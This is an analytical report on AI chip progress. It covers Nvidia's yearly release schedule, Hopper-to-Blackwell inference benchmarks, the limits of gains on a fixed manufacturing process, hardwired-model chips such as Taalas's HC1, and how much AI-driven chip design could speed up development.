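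### Nvidia's move to a yearly rhythm

Nvidia used to release a new data-centre architecture about every two years. In June 2024 Huang said the company would start releasing one every year. The dates in the table come mostly from Nvidia's announcements.

| Generation | First announced | First shipments | High volume | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere (A100) | May 2020 | May 2020 | 2020 | New architecture and process (7 nm) |
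| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 | New architecture and process (a version of 5 nm) |
| Hopper (H200) | November 2023 | Mid-2024 | Late 2024 | Memory only |
| Blackwell (B200) | March 2024 | Around December 2024 | 2025 | New architecture; two processor chips in one package; improved version of the same process |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | June 2024 | July 2025 | Late 2025 | Revised processor and more memory; same process |
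| Rubin | June 2024 | August 2026 | 2027, by Patel's forecast | New architecture, process (3 nm) and memory (HBM4) |
| Rubin Ultra | June 2024 | Planned for 2027 | | Larger package, more memory and a new rack |
| Feynman | March 2025 | Planned for 2028 | | New architecture |

Despite Nvidia's "yearly rhythm", the gap between its new architectures has shrunk only from 29 months (A100 to H100) to 26 (H100 to B200) and then 20 (B200 to Rubin). Feynman is due about two years after Rubin. Nvidia keeps to a yearly schedule mainly by releasing an improved version of each architecture before the next one.

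Announcements are a poor guide to when chips will arrive. Nvidia announced the A100 when it was already shipping, but named Rubin 26 months before the first shipments. Even after Huang said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin, the system that pairs Rubin with Nvidia's Vera processor, was in "full production", the first systems took another seven months to ship.

Once shipments began, the ramp was fast. Vera Rubin earned $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That was about 19% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. By 1 December the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, its fastest ramp ever, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). At 72 processors per rack, that is about 72,000 processors a month, or 860,000 a year. Patel expects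 millions a year in 2027.

Suppliers had to prepare long before the first delivery. Samsung was already selling HBM4 for Vera Rubin in volume when it announced its first-quarter results, months before the racks shipped. Each rack needs 576 stacks of this memory. The change of generation still left a gap for the companies that assemble servers. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reported in August that Taiwanese server makers were filling it with older Nvidia systems, Google and Amazon machines, and ordinary servers.

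Customers then have to install the racks. Nvidia plans to sell containers of seven racks assembled in advance by Foxconn. It says they could cut the time to build a data centre on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD announced its own yearly release schedule in June 2024 and has alternated small and large changes much as Nvidia has. Its MI325X, which shipped in late 2024, was mainly the 2023 MI300X with more and faster memory. The MI350 series of 2025 had a new architecture and moved the main processor chips to a 3 nm process. AMD planned the MI400 series for 2026, with main chips made on TSMC's 2 nm process.

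新智元 says Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each take about two years per generation, but recent launches have come faster. Google opened its Trillium TPU to cloud customers in December 2024 and its successor, Ironwood, in November 2025. Amazon did the same with Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later.

### How a company can launch every year

A company can release a chip every year, even if each one takes three years, by overlapping generations as TSMC does with its process nodes:

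generations in progress = years per generation × launches per year

If each generation takes three years and a company launches one every year, it has three generations in progress at once. If it launches one every two years, it has an average of one and a half. Launching twice as often therefore takes about twice as much engineering work per year, unless the company makes smaller changes each time.

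OpenAI already develops its chip generations in parallel. In August 2026, it was still qualifying Jalapeño while the second generation was "deep in development" and the third was taking shape.

Smaller changes take less work because engineers can reuse much of the previous product. Nvidia's H200 used the same processor as the H100 with better memory. Blackwell Ultra kept Blackwell's manufacturing process, so its designers didn't have to learn new layout rules. Vera Rubin has a new processor but keeps Blackwell's basic rack design, which Nvidia calls Oberon.

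Because of this overlap, engineers must make most of the decisions about the next chip before customers have used the current one at scale. If Nvidia learned in December 2026 that customers wanted a different balance of memory and computing, it would be too late to change much in a chip due in 2027.

### Has the yearly rhythm made progress faster?

More frequent launches don't speed up progress if each one brings a smaller gain. Tripling performance every two years is the same rate as multiplying it by 1.73 every year.

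Launching more often does help buyers a little, because the newest chip on sale is more up to date. Suppose the best possible design improves smoothly by a factor of 1.5 a year. The newest chip on sale is then one year behind the best design on average if launches come every two years, and six months behind if they come every year. Moving from two-year to yearly launches therefore gives buyers chips that are about 22% better on average (1.5 to the power of one half), but this is a one-time gain.

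Nvidia's published specifications offer a rough test of whether progress sped up. The maximum speed for 16-bit calculations rose from 312 trillion a second on the A100 to 989 trillion on the H100, 2,250 trillion on the B200 and about 4,000 trillion on Rubin. For 8-bit calculations, it rose from 624 trillion a second on the A100 to 1,979 trillion on the H100, 4,500 trillion on the B200 and about 17,500 trillion on Rubin. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

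| Step | Years between first shipments | 16-bit gain | 16-bit gain per year | 8-bit gain | 8-bit gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 to H100 | 2.4 | 3.2 times | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| H100 to B200 | 2.2 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.7 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

After the change, progress slowed slightly at 16-bit precision. It sped up a lot at 8-bit precision because Nvidia devoted more of Rubin to low-precision arithmetic. AI companies increasingly use low precision, so they benefit from this gain, but it reflects what Nvidia chose to improve and can't continue indefinitely.

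One chip generation is also too little evidence to credit the release schedule for Rubin's gain. Unlike the B200, Rubin moved to a new manufacturing process, so it should have gained more on any schedule.

The B200's gain also looks much smaller if you count the silicon. Each package contains two large processor chips, and each of those is only 14% faster at 16 bits than an H100. Most of the improvement came from using twice as many chips, which doesn't raise performance per wafer. (Patel's interviewer, who put the B100 at about three times the A100, was presumably comparing single chips.)

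Tests with real AI models show larger gains. Shan and colleagues put Vera Rubin at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the first Blackwell racks, while Nvidia claims ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) for the same power. These results depend heavily on the model and the software, which also improves between chip launches, so they are weaker evidence about the pace of chip design.

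Epoch AI's price-performance figures show faster progress since 2023 than over the longer record. But the speed-up began before the yearly release schedule did, and the figures depend on prices as well as chip design.

### How much slack is left

Blackwell's launch shows how a fairly small mistake can delay a chip. In August 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had changed one of Blackwell's masks to improve yield, and that the production ramp would begin in the quarter starting that November (The Next Platform, 2024). Press reports put the delay at three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*.

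The flaw in Nvidia's Blackwell GPU only lowered the yield. Wccftech reported that the chip worked and that the fix needed no functional changes. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the flaw was "100% NVIDIA's fault", and noted that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chips, all ramping up production at the same time (HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*). A fault in any one of those chips can delay the whole system.

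Nvidia had promised shipments in the second half of 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that the new date was still within that period, though late in it. A second respin of the same length would have pushed the launch into 2025.

The first Blackwell racks, which joined 72 processors into one system, also had problems with overheating and faulty connections, according to press reports in late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia may have avoided repeating these problems with Vera Rubin by keeping the same rack design.

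Nvidia's next rack, Kyber, is a bigger change. It holds 144 of the company's processor packages and connects its parts through a large circuit board called a midplane. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems making this board had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, to 2028 (The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026)). Nvidia had shown the rack on stage only three months earlier. According to James's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

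Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). But Huang didn't address the Kyber reports when he promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin later that month (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November Nvidia again called its roadmap "on track" but didn't confirm when Kyber would ship.

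If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in its current racks in 2027 but would have no proven way to connect more of the chips into one system. Kyber would arrive in 2028, the year Nvidia has planned for Feynman.

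## How much better can chips get on the same manufacturing process?

Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell shows that AI hardware can improve a lot with little improvement in manufacturing. TSMC makes both generations on close variants of its 5 nm process that Nvidia calls 4 nm. At the same numerical precision, a Blackwell B200 does only about 2.3 times as many calculations a second as a Hopper H100. But Patel says Blackwell's advantage is "on the order of 20x" when large models such as DeepSeek's produce 100 tokens a second for each user.

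The speed matters because a system can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. A fair comparison holds each user's speed fixed and measures the system's total output.

### Measured gains from Hopper to Blackwell

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the two generations on DeepSeek R1. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) replayed recorded coding-agent sessions and counted how many agents each system could serve at an acceptable speed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) also replayed agent sessions. The AA-AgentPerf figures in the table come from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper*. The GB300 is a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra processors.

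| Test | Model | What it compares | Blackwell's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | Tokens per dollar at 40 tokens a second per user | 9.7 times |
| Patel and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | Tokens per dollar at 116 tokens a second per user | Up to 65 times |
| Artificial Analysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents per megawatt, GB300 against H200 | 24 times |
| Artificial Analysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents per processor, GB300 against H200 | 41 times |
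| Quilici and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | Performance per dollar, B300 against H100 | 12 times |

Patel's figure of 20 is well within this range. But 9.7 is probably the best figure for ordinary service, because a typical provider served DeepSeek R1 at about 35 tokens a second per user.

The advantage grows at higher speeds because Hopper has to drop nearly all its users as it nears its maximum speed. Its total output then falls towards zero, so almost any newer chip looks far better. At the other extreme, Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 could still compete with the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro when few users shared the system.

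Engineers have also put less work into Hopper's software lately. Nvidia tuned the GB300 for Artificial Analysis' test, but Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that that chip might have more room to improve. Nvidia cites the same test to claim an advantage of up to 20 times for the GB300. With equal tuning, the gap might be somewhat smaller.

### Where the gain came from

DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its weights, the about 670 billion numbers it learned in training, form many groups called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. When the model writes its answer, the processors spend more time reading weights from memory than doing arithmetic.

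Thirty-two processors working as one group can share a single copy of the model, so each reads only about 21 billion parameters. If they work as four groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, so each processor reads about 84 billion. The larger group is much more efficient, but its processors have to exchange data constantly.

Hopper servers connect eight processors through Nvidia's fast NVLink, while the GB200 and GB300 racks connect 72. Data sent outside that group travels over a network 7 to 10 times slower. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* describes the same limit in all eight-processor systems, including those with B200s or AMD chips.

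The benchmarks allow a rough breakdown of the gain per processor:

- **Memory:** A B200 reads from its memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100.
- **Connections:** At 60 tokens a second per user, each processor in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-processor server.
- **Number format:** The GB300's largest advantage over the H100 was 65 times with both using 8-bit numbers, and 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. The shorter format therefore contributed a factor of about 1.5.

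These factors multiply to about 11. They come from different tests, so the product is only a guide, but it suggests that the much larger gaps at high speeds mostly reflect Hopper's speed limit.

Nvidia can't expect to triple output again by connecting more processors. Patel and colleagues found that the 72-processor rack had almost no advantage at 130 tokens a second per user, because so few users shared the system that the work fitted into eight processors. Quilici and colleagues found that, for a smaller model called MiniMax M3, eight-processor servers delivered more per dollar than the racks.

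Software can raise chips' output without any new manufacturing. Nvidia says better software cut the cost of serving gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026) reported that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, had tripled the peak throughput of B200s compared with vLLM, a widely used serving program. On gpt-oss-120b, the B200s beat every comparable published result for the GB300.

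These gains also run out. Patel and colleagues saw no improvement over four months on one well-tuned H200 setup, which was already close to its theoretical peak.

### Was Blackwell a trend break?

Some of Blackwell's advantage comes from using more silicon and memory. A GB300 processor has two dies (single pieces of silicon) where the H200 has one, and 288 gigabytes of HBM where the H200 has 141. If it served 41 times as many agents, it served about 20 times as many per die and per gigabyte. The rack also needs extra chips to connect its processors, so the gain per wafer was a little lower, but still far more than any new process node offers.

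A 9.7-fold gain per dollar equals about eight years of progress at the long-run rate of 32% a year, or nearly six at the recent rate of 49%. The B200 arrived a little over two years after the H100, so Blackwell was about six years ahead of the long-run trend, or three and a half years ahead of the recent one. The 65-fold gain equals 15 years of progress at the long-run rate, or a little over 10 at the recent rate. It would pass the ten-year test at the long-run rate even after subtracting the two years between the chips, but only for customers who want unusually fast answers.

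This comparison makes Blackwell look better than it should, because Epoch AI's rates measure peak arithmetic per dollar, and by that measure Blackwell was an ordinary new generation. The serving benchmarks go back only to 2025, so they can't show how fast the cost of serving was falling before then. If it was already falling faster than the cost of arithmetic, Blackwell was less exceptional than it looks.

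### How fast capacity for AI agents is growing

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates how many AI agents all the chips sold to date could run. That capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

Li used an index, described in his *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The reason for the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), is that a chip's performance at running models can improve much more than its raw speed suggests.

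These figures show how much better balanced the new chips are. Suppose the world started the year with one unit each of 8-bit computing power and agent capacity, and retired no old chips. During the year it added 1.6 units of computing power and 3.6 units of agent capacity, so the new chips had about 2.25 times as much agent capacity per unit of computing power as the old ones.

That equals two to three years of progress at the usual rates, on top of the gain in arithmetic. It's substantial, but much less than the 20-fold gaps in the benchmarks. The older stock already included many Blackwells, and an index for the whole market doesn't focus on the speeds at which Hopper does worst.

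### Dally's thousandfold gain

In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained how a single Nvidia chip had become a thousand times faster at running AI models in ten years. He divided the gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Can designers repeat it on a fixed process? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter number formats | 16 | Only partly |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | Hardly at all |
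| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 | No |
| Sparsity | 2 | Perhaps once more |

Without the better processes, the gain would still have been 400-fold, or about 82% a year. At that rate, chips would improve a hundredfold in under eight years with no new process, but the two largest factors behind that gain are nearly exhausted.

Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers over the decade. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so multiplying 8-bit numbers takes about a sixteenth of the circuitry needed for 32-bit numbers. Blackwell then added 4-bit arithmetic, but this only doubled peak speed because the rest of the chip doesn't shrink as fast as the multipliers.

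A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Designers get acceptable results by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor, which takes up some extra memory. The number of bits can be halved at most twice more, to 2 bits with four possible values and then to 1 bit with two. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would be four times as fast, provided the models still worked well.

The start-up Taalas has already tried 3-bit weights. Its first chip combines them with 6-bit weights, but its next generation will use 4-bit weights (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). This is only one company's choice, but it suggests that 3-bit weights reduced quality too much to justify the silicon they saved.

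Complex instructions reduce the energy a chip spends fetching and decoding instructions. By Dally's figures, this overhead for a simple multiply-and-add was about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic itself. Modern chips multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which has cut the overhead to roughly a fifth of the arithmetic energy, so removing the rest would save very little.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's hardware can skip two weights in every group of four, but developers first have to prepare a model so that half its weights are zero, and many don't. Skipping three in four would double the speed again if models still worked well with that many zeros.

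Optimistically, the remaining gains are a factor of 4 from shorter numbers, 1.2 from instructions and 2 from sparsity, which multiply to about tenfold. Forethought considers a hundredfold improvement possible, but its estimate also includes new manufacturing technology. Dally's list, however, covers only the work inside one chip, and the move from Hopper to Blackwell gained more from memory and connections.

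### The accelerator wall

Dally's division also understates manufacturing's contribution. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times as many as Nvidia's K20X of 2012, and its designers needed them for the circuits that carry out those complex instructions.

In their 2019 paper "The Accelerator Wall", Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University tried to separate the two effects. They used the data sheets of thousands of chips to model how much performance should rise from better transistors alone, given a chip's process, size and power. They then divided the actual improvement by that figure:

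specialisation return = total performance gain ÷ gain expected from better transistors

A return of 1 means designers added nothing beyond what the new transistors provided. Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to video decoders, graphics chips, Bitcoin miners and neural network chips. In the mature fields, the return had levelled off. Bitcoin miners, for example, had improved several hundredfold, but nearly all of the improvement came from better transistors. Neural network chips did better because the field was young and its algorithms were still changing quickly.

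Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected the trends to 5 nm, which they took to be the limit of transistor scaling. They concluded that specialised chips would soon stop improving, because a fixed number of transistors can be arranged in only so many ways to do the same computation.

Their account of arithmetic has held up fairly well. The K20X ran at about 0.7 gigahertz and the H100 runs at about 1.8. A crude version of their method multiplies the 11-fold increase in transistors by the 2.5-fold increase in speed, for an expected gain of about 28-fold. The actual gain was 1,000-fold, so the specialisation return was about 36, as high as you would expect in a young field.

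The return was far lower from Hopper to Blackwell. Each Blackwell die has 30% more transistors than an H100 but is only 14% faster at 16-bit arithmetic, so the return was slightly below 1. If Blackwell uses 4-bit numbers and Hopper uses 8-bit ones, each Blackwell die is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and the return is about 1.75.

Google's TPUs show a similar decline. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the first TPU ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency, even though it was made on an older process. That speedup equals about 12 years of progress at the long-run rate.

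The newest TPU competes with chips that are already specialised for AI, and its lead is much smaller. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. That equals only about one year of progress, or one and a half years at the long-run rate. Part of the lead may come from price rather than design, since Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%.

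Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied individual chips doing a fixed task, so the wall they described did not stop whole AI systems from improving. A faster connection between 72 processors can triple their combined output without improving the arithmetic performance of any one of them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument implies that such gains will also run out on a fixed manufacturing process, but it doesn't establish how close AI systems are to that point.

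### Chips that keep the whole model on silicon

Several companies avoid slow reads from HBM by keeping a model's weights on the processor itself. Each user gets answers much faster, but this takes a lot of silicon. The table compares speeds for one user on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024.

| Chip | Process | Tokens a second for one user | Cost per million tokens | What buyers give up |
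| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | About 750 | No comparable figure | Large models need hundreds of chips |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5 nm | About 1,800 in 2024 | $0.10 (price) | Large models need several wafer-sized chips |
| Etched's chip | 4 nm, as announced in 2024 | None published | None published | Runs only transformers |
| Taalas HC1 | 6 nm | About 17,000 | $0.0075 (estimated cost) | Runs only one model |

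Groq's first chip holds only 230 megabytes, so storing a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take about 300 chips. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and unveiled its own Groq 3 chip three months later, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

Cerebras makes a single chip from almost a whole wafer. It is 57 times as large as an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of memory (Willison 2024, *Cerebras Inference*). The same 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights would need four of these chips. OpenAI now serves some of its users on Cerebras chips, so there is demand for the speed. But neither company has shown a large fall in the cost of computation, so neither has broken the price-performance trend.

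Etched builds chips that run only transformers, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots. In 2024 it forecast that a server with eight of its chips would produce 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model. Kleiner Perkins, an Etched investor, says the trading firm Jane Street now uses the chips for production work. It gives no speeds, so there is nothing yet to compare with the trend.

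Part of Etched's approach is to run transistors at a lower voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the power they use for switching to about a quarter. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so doing the same work in the same time takes more silicon. This helps a company that is short of electricity, but it makes a wafer shortage worse.

### Taalas and the fixed-model chip

Taalas goes furthest by building the weights into the chip's circuits. Its HC1 chip can't load another model, although users can change the length of text it handles and add small adjustments called low-rank adapters, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). In return, the chip needs no HBM, one of the main bottlenecks in AI hardware. It also uses an older process that needs few EUV exposures.

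Taalas measured the HC1's speed itself and said it was 73 times that of an H200. The comparison is for a single user, who gets 17,000 tokens a second from an HC1 and, by implication, about 230 from an H200. But an H200 can serve many users at once, and if it served 73 at that speed, its total output would match what the HC1 gives one user. The published figures don't show how many users an HC1 can serve at once, so they are little help in estimating its output per wafer.

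The cost figures are more relevant. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the HC1's cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, 13 times cheaper than Cerebras. A 13-fold gain would equal about nine years of progress at the long-run rate, or six to seven at the recent rate. But this compares Taalas's estimated cost with Cerebras's selling price. Cerebras also isn't the cheapest competitor, because it competes on speed.

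Taalas has also run DeepSeek R1 on a group of chips, so far only in simulation, at 7.6 cents per million tokens. Patel and colleagues' benchmark implies a cost of up to about $2.96 per million output tokens on H200s, roughly 39 times as much. Blackwell delivers about ten times as much per dollar as Hopper, so Taalas's advantage over current hardware would be only about fourfold, or three and a half to five years of progress.

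Larger models would need many chips, but not an unreasonable number. Taalas designed its second chip, the HC2, for models of about 20 billion parameters. If a larger model can be split across several HC2s, DeepSeek R1 would take about 34 of them, and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 140. That is close to the 144 processor dies in a Blackwell rack.

Chips with a model built in become outdated as newer models come out. The model in Taalas's HC1 was already 19 months old when the company announced the chip in February 2026. Taalas says it can now turn a new model into working hardware in two months. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between models, so a fab can presumably prepare most of each wafer in advance and finish it when the model arrives.

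A two-month wait would be acceptable if each model stayed in use for years. If the cost estimate assumes that a chip is used for five years, but customers want a better model after one, the hardware cost per token would be five times as high, which would more than cancel the fourfold advantage over Blackwell. Fixed-model chips therefore make most sense for routine work that an older model does well enough. They also can't train new models.

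SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported that AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. AMD wants to use Taalas's chips alongside ordinary GPUs, which would let a data centre run its most stable models on fixed chips and everything else on programmable ones. But heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1 as a technology demonstrator, and AMD hasn't yet shown that it can make such chips for frontier models in volume.

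## How much of chip design can AI speed up, and what would that gain?

With AI, some parts of chip design that used to take engineers weeks or months can already take hours or days. The overall saving is smaller, because every design still has to go through the fab. If design takes 18 months and everything after it takes 12, even instant design would cut the total by only 60%. AI would matter more if it found much better designs, but so far there is less evidence for this than for faster design.

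### Layout

The best-known example is AlphaChip, a Google system that decides where to put the large components of a circuit, such as its memory arrays. Their positions affect the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use. According to *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google's engineers needed several weeks to place the components by hand.

AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game in which it places components one at a time on an empty grid, then gets a score based on wire length and crowding. Practising on older circuits first makes it better and faster. In a 2021 Nature paper, the Google team reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human ones on every key measure. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in a 2020 TPU, 15 in a 2021 TPU and 25 in Trillium, which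 Google taped out in 2022.

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. A 2022 study inside Google favoured simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google declined to publish the study because a review committee thought the data didn't support its conclusions. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) also found that annealing did better on public circuits. Igor Markov, a co-author of the internal study, then published a critique based on both studies.

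Goldie and her co-authors replied that Cheng's group hadn't pre-trained AlphaChip, had used too little computing power, had stopped training early and had tested it on circuits for old 45 and 12 nm processes. They added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Nature investigated and let the AlphaChip paper stand, with an addendum.

In a later revision, Cheng and colleagues dealt with most of these objections. They used Google's own pre-trained model, trained it for twice as long as Google suggested and added 7 nm circuits. Annealing still scored better than AlphaChip in six of nine tests, and a commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight. For one processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, annealing about 900 and the Cadence tool fewer than three.

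Google has different evidence from a blind trial in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1 on 20 sections of a TPU, with a few ties. Outsiders can't repeat that trial without Google's circuits. AlphaChip may well have helped Google in 2020 but offer little today to a company with good commercial software.

Either way, the possible gains are fairly small. In one of Cheng's tests, the Cadence layout had 34% less wiring than AlphaChip's, but the finished circuit used only 5% less power. And if AlphaChip saves six weeks, it shortens a 30-month project by about 5%.

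### Circuits

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had simplified the logic of a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices by removing unnecessary bits, even though engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. The new version passed tests for correctness, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent was a regular tool in TPU design by May 2026, but gives no figure for the area or power saved.

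The saving is probably modest for the whole chip. If such circuits took up a third of a TPU and AlphaEvolve made them 5% smaller, the chip would shrink by less than 2%.

In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had similarly improved circuits in its manufactured Jalapeño chip, and said it was now using the same approach with AMD. Hart (2026) reports in *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency* that AI models wrote more than half of the chip's core.

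### Agents that design complete chips

Several teams have gone further and had AI agents design a whole chip or a large block of one. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave agents a 219-word description of a simple processor called VerCore. The agents wrote the logic, compared its behaviour with that of a reference simulator, and traced and fixed the fault when the two differed. They then produced the physical layout and revised the logic where signals arrived too late.

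Two months later the same team, at the start-up Verkor, published a harder case. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes VerTQ, a circuit block that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory while it generates text. The agents worked from a research paper on the compression method, existing software and about a page of instructions.

Architect Labs, another start-up, announced a small AI accelerator called Redwood in August 2026. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reported on a processor called Frostbite. The table below mentions FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips that can imitate other circuits.

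| Design | Time taken | Human input | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerCore | 12 hours | 219 words | Layout for an academic model of a 7 nm process |
| VerTQ | 80 hours | About a page | Simulation and an FPGA layout |
| Redwood | Under two weeks | A specification by two architects | Running AI models on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | | | Tests before manufacture |

None of these four designs had been manufactured when their makers announced them. They are also small. VerTQ would cover about 2 to 18 square millimetres on TSMC's 16 nm process, depending on the version, while a large AI processor covers about 800. The difference in design difficulty is smaller than the difference in area suggests, because an AI processor consists largely of copies of a few blocks.

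The performance figures need similar caution. Architect Labs projects that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano if Samsung made it on an 8 nm process. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that the projection starts from measurements on an FPGA. Frostbite's figure is 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, or 3.83 times on programs without AI tuning. Neither comparison shows that agents can beat the best data-centre chips, because the Jetson is a small computer for robots and an in-order core is a simple kind of processor.

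Agents also fail often. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) describes a test of six agents on 33 tasks that ran from a specification to a physical layout. 25% of the digital designs and 35% of the analog ones met the requirements. Agents overlooked how a change at one stage would affect another, and sometimes lost a working version while trying to improve it.

A 25% success rate could still be useful because a company can run an agent many times and keep the best result. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, at least one of ten would work 94% of the time. But the failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks, and the company needs a reliable way to tell which designs work.

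Investors are betting that agents will improve. The researchers behind AlphaChip founded Ricursive Intelligence, which was valued at $4 billion after its Series A round, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). The company aims to shorten design times drastically and make custom chips common. So far it has released a general-purpose variant of the language model that runs its design platform (Ricursive Intelligence, *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*). ChipAgents, which builds agents that design and check chips, has raised about $134 million, including $60 million in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*).

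Established software companies are also developing AI for chip design. Synopsys plans to release Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents, by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

### What faster design would save

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and ramp up. For the third row of the table, suppose also that verification takes half the design time and that AI can't shorten it.

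| What AI does | Design | Everything after design | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Makes all design work twice as fast | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Makes everything except verification ten times as fast | 9.9 | 12 | 21.9 |
| Makes all design work ten times as fast | 1.8 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Makes design instant | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A tenfold speed-up in design therefore cuts the total to about 14 months rather than 3. Making design instant would save less than two more months, while a single respin would add three to six.

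Krishna and colleagues expect agents to let teams tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. If the steps after tape-out still take 12 months, those chips would arrive in 15 to 18 months instead of 30 to 48.

If chips were designed 16 months faster, each new chip could use ideas that are 16 months more recent, though launches wouldn't necessarily be more frequent because companies overlap their chip generations. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, the chips on sale would offer about 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as they otherwise would. At the long-run rate of 32%, they would offer about 1.5 times as much. Buyers would get this gain only once, and chips would then improve at the old rate.

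However, faster design also raises the rate of progress if designers need to see how one chip performs before they can improve the next. Cutting each cycle from 30 months to 13.8 would then allow at most 2.2 times as many cycles in the same period.

### Why better designs matter more

Better designs can raise the rate of progress without shortening the cycle. If price-performance grows 49% a year, it improves by a factor of 7.3 over five years. Shipping every chip 16 months sooner raises that to about 12.6. If AI instead found designs good enough to double price-performance every year, the five-year improvement would be a factor of 32, even if each chip still took 30 months.

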